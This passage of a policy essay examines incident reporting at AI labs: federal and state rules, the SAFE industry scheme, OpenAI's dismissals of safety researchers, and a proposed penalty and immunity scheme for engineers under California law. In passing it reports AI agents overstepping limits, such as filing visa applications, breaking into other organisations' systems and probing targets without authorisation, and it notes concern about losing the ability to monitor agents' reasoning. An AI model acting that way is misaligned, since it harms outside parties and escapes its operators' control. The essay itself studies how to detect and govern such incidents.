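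Another federal bill could weaken California's protection indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. But according to a summary one of its sponsors issued in November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. If it did remove California's duties, a lab would have fewer state rules to break, so fewer reports would count as disclosures of a legal breach. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would also bar states from requiring incident reports.

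### Reports made by companies

Two newer schemes collect reports from organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on August 4. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies drafted the proposal and opened it to public comment. They want members to report incidents and near misses confidentially, and to analyse them to learn from them rather than assign blame. They cite NASA's aviation reporting system as a model.

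Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes draft terms under which members would report when an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

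Members would have to report an incident even if they had believed the target was simulated, as several labs did in 2026. They would also preserve the agent's prompts and actions, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. This evidence would help investigators, but it could also show which employee had given the agent access.

SAFE has no safe harbour, so a company gets no formal legal protection when it discloses something damaging. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. That may be enough for companies, but SAFE is less like NASA's system in how it treats individuals. A pilot who reports to NASA gets a receipt that can spare her a fine. The draft terms Axios describes give an engineer nothing comparable, and her employer would still decide what happened to her pay.

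In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications, a new White House task force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

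The force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

A lab that must report to the government immediately has a greater need for prompt reports from its own staff. But the force also expects companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. An engineer might reasonably worry that a candid account to her safety team would reach a prosecutor. Danish pilots had a similar worry before Parliament gave them immunity, and early accounts of the American process mention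 no such protection.

### OpenAI's former exit terms

Employees judge a promise partly by how the company has behaved before. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to accept nondisclosure terms and a ban on criticising the company (non-disparagement), or risk losing all their vested equity. The threat amounted to a clawback, but it was unrelated to carelessness at work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the provision. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI was correcting its exit paperwork, The Hindu reported. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual, according to AIWI. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

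OpenAI never carried out the threat, which matters, but an unused threat can still influence people. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. The company backed down after press coverage. Someone less willing to take that risk might have signed and kept quiet, and records of cancelled shares would not show it.

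In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI now publishes a policy that expressly allows staff to report to government agencies, though it still prohibits them from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

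OpenAI withdrew the terms, which counts in its favour. But even Altman, its chief executive, said he had been unaware of this power, and an engineer deciding whether to admit a lapse may likewise not have noticed what powers the documents governing her stock give the company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It first said that they had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of offences including passing material to an outside AI safety organisation.

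Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

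Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

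Wang's account is the most relevant to self-reporting. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI, adds that Wang says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

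OpenAI denies that it punished the three for their views. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says that it generally keeps employment matters private.

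In the same public statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". This is the closest it has publicly come to the assurance the engineer needs. But OpenAI made the promise while defending three dismissals, and it did not specify any conditions, procedure or right of appeal.

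If Wang's account is complete, she reported an honest mistake at once and lost her job over it. If OpenAI's account is right, the email was at most one part of a more serious pattern, and staff can learn little from the case about how the company treats an isolated slip. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Her case does fit the gap in OpenAI's policy, which counts "improper system access" as misconduct without any test of intent.

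Wiblin relays a later Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. That would support OpenAI's claim that it was concerned about sensitive information, but it would not show that any of the three had leaked anything. On October 31, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

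The researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But a colleague with several million dollars in unvested stock may become more cautious just because she can't tell which account of the dismissals is true.

Confidentiality makes this worse for any lab that does forgive mistakes. The lab usually has good reason to keep a pardon private, so hardly anyone hears about it, while the whole company notices a dismissal. A lab could forgive ninety-nine self-reports out of a hundred and still be known to its engineers mainly for the one it punished.

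## How a lab could penalise serious lapses and keep self-reporting safe

A lab that wants staff to believe it forgives mistakes has to say beforehand which lapses it will forgive, who will decide, and what evidence they may use. The scheme below combines rules from aviation, American environmental enforcement and the economics of self-reporting. No AI lab has tested it, and the dollar amounts are illustrative.

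### The rules

1. The lab cancels unvested stock only because of what a person did. Nobody's pay, including a manager's, depends on the number of incidents or reports.
2. An employee who promptly reports her own honest error or at-risk behaviour loses nothing. "Promptly" means within two working days of noticing the lapse, or later if nobody has started looking into it.
3. Immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful violations or falsified records, which cost $600,000 if the lab finds them. Someone who promptly reports her own recklessness or wilful violation loses $60,000 instead. Falsification earns no discount.
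4. Knowingly hiding a lapse costs another $200,000. The lab has to show that the employee knew about it.
5. A small office receives the reports. It may not give names to anyone who decides pay, promotions or stock grants.
6. The lab can impose the full $600,000 on someone who reported promptly only if it found the evidence independently of her report.
7. A panel decides each case. Its members are a manager from another department, a representative whom staff elect, and an outsider. It can penalise someone only if all three agree.

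A wilful violation here means deliberately breaking a safety rule without honestly believing it was safe to do so. The airline reporting programme is stricter and excludes almost every knowing breach from protection. The looser definition protects an engineer who, like the rest of her team, skips the network check and honestly believes this is safe, but the panel then has to decide whether she really believed that.

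To reduce her uncertainty, the panel could presume that a report qualifies for immunity unless it finds otherwise. Congress created a similar presumption for airline reports in 2018, according to the FAA. Including a staff representative would be harder than in aviation, where unions usually provide one. Wei and Heim note that unions are virtually non-existent in the AI industry, so the representative would depend on the lab for her own stock and have no organisation to support her.

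Contractors need separate terms. The airline programme covers a contractor's staff only if the contract binds them and their employer to the programme's rules. A lab could put the same clause in its contract with a company such as Irregular, which builds test environments. The contractor would also have to promise immunity to its own employees, because it pays them.

### What the engineer would lose

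The engineer has $2 million in unvested stock, and the lab discovers one hidden lapse in ten. The table applies the scheme to the four versions of her open connection. In every version except the first, she finds the open connection the next morning.

| What she did | Loss if she reports it | Loss if she says nothing and the lab finds out | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the route open by mistake and never noticed | $0, if she later notices | $0 | $0 |
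| Skipped the check, as her whole team does | $0, plus coaching | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Skipped the check after a clear warning | $60,000 | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Left the route open by mistake, noticed and hid it | $0, if she had reported it instead | $200,000, or $800,000 if she altered the logs | $20,000, or $80,000 |

She would lose the same amount whether her agent did nothing overnight or broke into a stranger's server. The lab would also set each loss in dollars and convert it into shares on the day of the decision, so that a rise in the share price before then wouldn't increase the penalty for the same lapse.

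An engineer who never noticed the open route owes nothing, which gives people who did notice a reason to pretend they didn't. The best evidence against them may be a log showing that they closed the route by hand at eight in the morning. An engineer who wanted to hide her mistake might therefore leave the route open, which is worse for everyone. Letting engineers report immediately without penalty removes most of the reason to do this, but only for those who trust the lab to keep its promise.

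The panel could also waive the $200,000 if the lab had taught the team to keep quiet by penalising earlier reports.

### Should a reckless engineer get a discount?

Denying all leniency to someone who knowingly endangered other people would give her a financial reason to stay silent, though charging her only $60,000 may seem far too lenient. If the lab used her report as evidence for the full penalty, she would lose $600,000 by reporting and an average of $80,000 by staying silent. If she cared only about the money, she would stay silent unless she put the chance of discovery above 75%.

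The discount makes reporting $20,000 cheaper than silence on average. It also weakens deterrence somewhat, because on the evening before the test, an engineer who plans to confess faces an average loss of $60,000, instead of the $80,000 faced by one who expects to stay silent.

The best reason for accepting this is that it protects people who weren't reckless. The engineer whose whole team skips the check may fear that the panel will misjudge her. If she puts that risk at 20%, reporting under full exclusion costs her an average of $120,000, while silence costs only $32,000. Reporting becomes the better choice only if she puts the risk below about 4%. With the discount, reporting costs her $12,000 on average, so she can come forward even if she doubts the panel's judgement.

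Regulators already give discounts to companies that report themselves. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation, or cuts it by 75%. A 75% cut would leave the engineer paying $150,000, so she would report only if she thought the lab had more than about a 19% chance of finding the lapse. That cut is too small if the lab finds only one hidden lapse in ten.

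A fixed charge of $60,000 has the same weakness when lapses are harder to discover. If the chance of discovery is 1%, silence costs a reckless engineer $8,000 on average, which is less than the charge, so she keeps quiet. The lab could make that chance easier to estimate by re-examining one test in ten at random and telling staff that it does so. This works for open routes and disabled safeguards, but not for a check that someone falsely claims to have made.

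A third option is to copy the airline programme's rule that a report can't be used as evidence for discipline, even if it describes recklessness. Someone who reported their own recklessness would then pay $600,000 only if independent evidence of it turned up.

| Treatment of a reckless engineer who reports | Average cost of reporting | Does she report if discovery is 10% likely? | If it is 1% likely? |
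|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | $600,000 | No, silence costs $80,000 | No, silence costs $8,000 |
| Fixed charge of $60,000 | $60,000 | Yes | No |
| Report can't count as evidence | $60,000 or $6,000 | Yes | Yes |

An advantage of the airline rule is that nobody needs to estimate the chance of discovery, because the average cost of reporting rises and falls with it. But the rule fails if reporting makes discovery much more likely. If her report started gossip that raised the chance from 10% to more than about 13%, staying silent would again cost her less on average. The lab would also hold a written admission of recklessness and, most of the time, take no money from the person who wrote it. Colleagues who found out might lose respect for the scheme.

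The fixed charge is probably the better compromise where logs or random checks can reveal a lapse. Where neither can, a lab may have to choose between getting reckless people to report their lapses and penalising them, though it could still bar them from running agent tests.

### Evidence the lab finds for itself

An older European aviation law had a form of the independent-evidence rule. Under its article *Protection of the source of information* (2008), governments would not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that came to their attention "only because they have been reported", except for gross negligence. The word "only" is hard to apply when a lab holds unread logs, because the lab could always claim that it would have found the evidence eventually.

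A register of inquiries would settle most of these disputes. Evidence would count as independent if, before the engineer's report arrived, an automatic alert or a named investigator had identified the test and the register showed this. Unread logs would not count. Suppose the engineer skips the check after a warning and reports it at 9 a.m. If an alert had flagged her test at 6 a.m., she would lose the full $600,000. If the first alert came at 10 a.m., she would lose $60,000, however clearly the logs showed what she had done. Someone outside the security team would have to keep the register for its entries to be credible.

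Some people will report only because they expect the lab to catch them. The EPA deals with this by requiring companies to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before a regulator would probably have found it. The second condition requires guessing what investigators would have done, so the register uses a time instead.

A last-minute report costs the lab little if the lapse was an honest error, because the engineer would have owed nothing for the lapse anyway. She can also explain why the route was open, which the lab can't learn from the alert. Even a reckless engineer has some reason to report, because doing so within two days avoids the concealment penalty, though she lost the discount when the alert came. If investigators have an 80% chance of establishing what she did, she would pay $640,000 on average by staying silent and $600,000 by reporting.

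Someone who hid a slip for three weeks and confesses after the inquiry begins has missed the deadline and owes $200,000. The panel should probably reduce the penalty if she gives a full account, since otherwise she gains nothing by talking.

### When the team can guess who reported

The office that handles reports can keep the engineer's name from her manager, but in a team of five he will probably work out who reported. Suppose that once he knows, she can expect to lose $50,000 in future bonuses and promotions. For an honest slip, silence costs her $25,000 on average: $20,000 for the risk of a concealment penalty and $5,000 for the risk that her manager finds out anyway. Reporting costs her more than silence if he is more than 50% likely to learn her name.

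The lab therefore has to protect her pay even when it can't keep her identity secret. The report-handling office could review every proposed bonus and stock grant before managers announce them. It would compare the awards of people who had reported lapses with those of colleagues doing similar work, and ask managers to justify unexplained drops. It would also have to ask about the pay of some people who hadn't reported, so that its questions didn't reveal who had. If her manager is certain to know that she reported, reporting will cost her more than silence unless these reviews prevent at least half of her $50,000 loss.

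A concealment penalty above $450,000 would have the same effect without any reviews. But the panel will sometimes wrongly conclude that an engineer noticed an open route, and a larger penalty would make that mistake much more costly for her.

Neither arrangement would reassure everyone. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people still fear being identified even in anonymous systems. Several labs could pay an outside organisation to receive their reports, so that the people who know the reporters' names would not work for the company that sets the reporters' pay. The FAA lets outside bodies such as the Air Charter Safety Foundation run airline programmes in a similar way.

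### When a regulator or court wants the report

A lab can't promise to withhold a report that a court orders it to hand over. Regulators may also demand more information in future. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, so a government could learn of the engineer's open route even though it caused no harm. Research cited by Wei and Heim suggests that people are less willing to use internal reporting systems when their employer must pass on reports with names attached.

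Where the law allows it, the lab can give a regulator the settings, the agent's logs and an account of the cause without naming anyone. It can also promise not to cut the self-reporter's pay if her name comes out. For that promise to hold, information from her report that returns to the lab by another route must not count as independent evidence. Otherwise a regulator could investigate because of her report, publish its findings, and give the lab apparently independent grounds for cancelling her stock.

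The lab should explain these limits before anyone reports, especially to people whose conduct might fall outside the immunity. Under the FAA's *AC 120 66C Appendix B*, a report in the airline programme loses its protection from public disclosure if the committee later decides that it should have excluded the report. GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbour for the company would help the engineer only if it also covered her or made the lab less inclined to look for someone to blame.

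### After a serious incident

The promise would be hardest to keep if the engineer reported a slip and the lab learned a week later that her agent had damaged thousands of servers. Journalists, victims and politicians would want to know why she had lost nothing. Aviation and environmental law offer little support for keeping the promise in such a case. The NASA waiver excludes accidents, and the EPA's policy excludes violations that cause serious environmental harm, as NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?* explains.

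A lab could copy that exclusion without discouraging many reports, because serious harm is likely to come to light anyway. But it would punish people for innocent mistakes because of what the agent did next, and it would teach staff that they can lose their immunity when someone important is angry.

It would be better to make the promise hard to break. The lab could write the immunity into each employee's stock agreement, so that employees could sue if it cancelled their shares in breach of that promise. It could also follow the FAA's procedure for high-profile events, in which the review committee tells senior management what happened and what the committee decided, but keeps the confidential details protected. Managers should not override their representative's judgement. The FAA warns that a programme will ultimately fail if the parties don't let their representatives exercise discretion.

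Airline committees can reopen a closed case when new evidence shows that they should have excluded it. A lab needs this power too, in case an engineer lied about a warning, but managers under pressure could abuse it. The panel should reopen a case only if there is new evidence about what the engineer did or knew. Evidence that the agent did more damage than anyone had realised would not be enough.

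The public would still have a remedy. The lab could compensate the victims, and its board could cut the pay of executives who had ignored earlier reports of the same fault, since the scheme penalises conduct at every level.

### What California law allows

Many AI lab employees work in California, where an employer has much more freedom to withhold stock that staff haven't yet earned than to recover pay they have already received.

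In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take 5% of his pay in company shares at a 25% discount, which he could keep only if he stayed for two years. He resigned early and lost both the shares and the pay he had exchanged for them. The California Supreme Court ruled that he had earned neither, because an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting the plan's conditions.

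A lab could try to use this reasoning by making grants vest only if the engineer has not engaged in reckless, wilful or falsifying conduct. The same agreement would have to cover concealment. The case does not settle whether this would work, because it involved someone who had left, and the engineer might still work at the lab. Putting the condition into new grants would be safer than adding it to old ones, which she already holds on different terms.

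Salary and other wages are much harder to take back. State law forbids employers to reclaim wages they have paid, and the court treated the restricted shares as a form of wage. Employers must bear losses from accidents and simple negligence as a cost of doing business, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Deductions*. Just culture protects honest error in a similar way. State wage orders appear to let an employer deduct for losses that an employee causes through dishonesty, wilful acts or gross negligence, but the department warns that such deductions may be unlawful. The state's labour standards enforcement division had already pointed to two court decisions against them (California DLSE, 1993). The wage orders mention only cash shortages, breakages and lost equipment, but courts have suggested in passing that the limits on deductions extend further, according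 to Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*.

A newer law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), prohibits contract terms that make workers repay a debt to their employer, or charge them a penalty, because their employment ends. It applies to contracts signed from January 1, 2026. If a lab's contract required the engineer to return vested stock on dismissal for recklessness, that term would probably be void, and the lab could owe each affected worker at least $5,000, plus legal costs. A lab can still recover part of some signing bonuses within two years if it dismisses someone for misconduct, provided that it met several conditions when it paid them.

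Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California's New Limitations on "Stay or Pay" Clauses* (2026) says that forfeiting unearned pay is "arguably" different, because the worker doesn't have to pay anything. It also warns that amending an older agreement may bring that agreement under the new law.

A California lab should therefore build the scheme on malus and assume that it mostly cannot recover vested stock. The engineer's unvested stock is enough to cover every penalty in the scheme. A founding employee whose shares have all vested might have nothing the lab could withhold, and the lab would then have to rely on withdrawing her permissions or dismissing her.

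### Checking whether staff are hiding lapses

The lab would need to know whether the scheme had made people more careful or only less willing to report lapses. It could compare self-reports with the findings of auditors who haven't seen those reports. The auditors would re-examine tests from the same period, using the same definition of a lapse.

Suppose staff report 60 lapses, the audit finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. Staff had therefore reported 24 of the 40 lapses in the audit, or 60%. If they reported the same proportion of all lapses, their 60 reports are 60% of the total, which must be about 100:

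60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

The two lists contain 76 different lapses, so an estimated 24 are on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total of 100 by about 20 in either direction.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the audit is equally likely to find a lapse whether or not someone reported it. This may well be false at an AI lab, because an obvious open route is easy for both staff and auditors to find, while a manager's spoken instruction to skip a check may appear on neither list. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. If there were another 50 lapses that nobody reported and no auditor could see, the lab would still estimate 100, but the true total would be 150 and staff would have reported only 40% of them.

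The estimate can also be too high. If auditors concentrated on teams that seldom report lapses, they would find few that staff had already disclosed. An overlap of 12 would double the estimate to 200, even if the true total were 100. Choosing tests at random would avoid this particular mistake.

The comparison is most useful when a lab makes it both before and after introducing penalties. In the earlier example, penalties cut lapses from 100 to 90 but halved the reporting rate to 30%, so the number of reports fell from 60 to 27. Managers who saw only that number might think safety had improved enormously. An audit that caught 40% of lapses would find 36, of which staff would have reported about 11. The estimated total would be about 88, so managers would see that lapses had hardly fallen and that reports had dropped mainly because staff were reporting a smaller share of them.

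Some lapses go unreported because the people responsible never noticed them. To identify the concealed ones, the lab would have to look for signs that someone knew, such as a route that was closed by hand without a report. When it uses the audit for this, it should remove names and keep the results away from pay decisions. If auditors' findings could cost people money, staff might start to hide lapses from the auditors as well. Both lists would then shrink, and the estimate could fall even though the number of lapses had not.

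Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Pilots have little reason to hide a collision with a bird. A lab should expect a lower figure for mistakes that could cost staff a bonus. If its estimate suddenly rose to 91%, the auditors might only be finding the same easy cases that staff were already willing to report.
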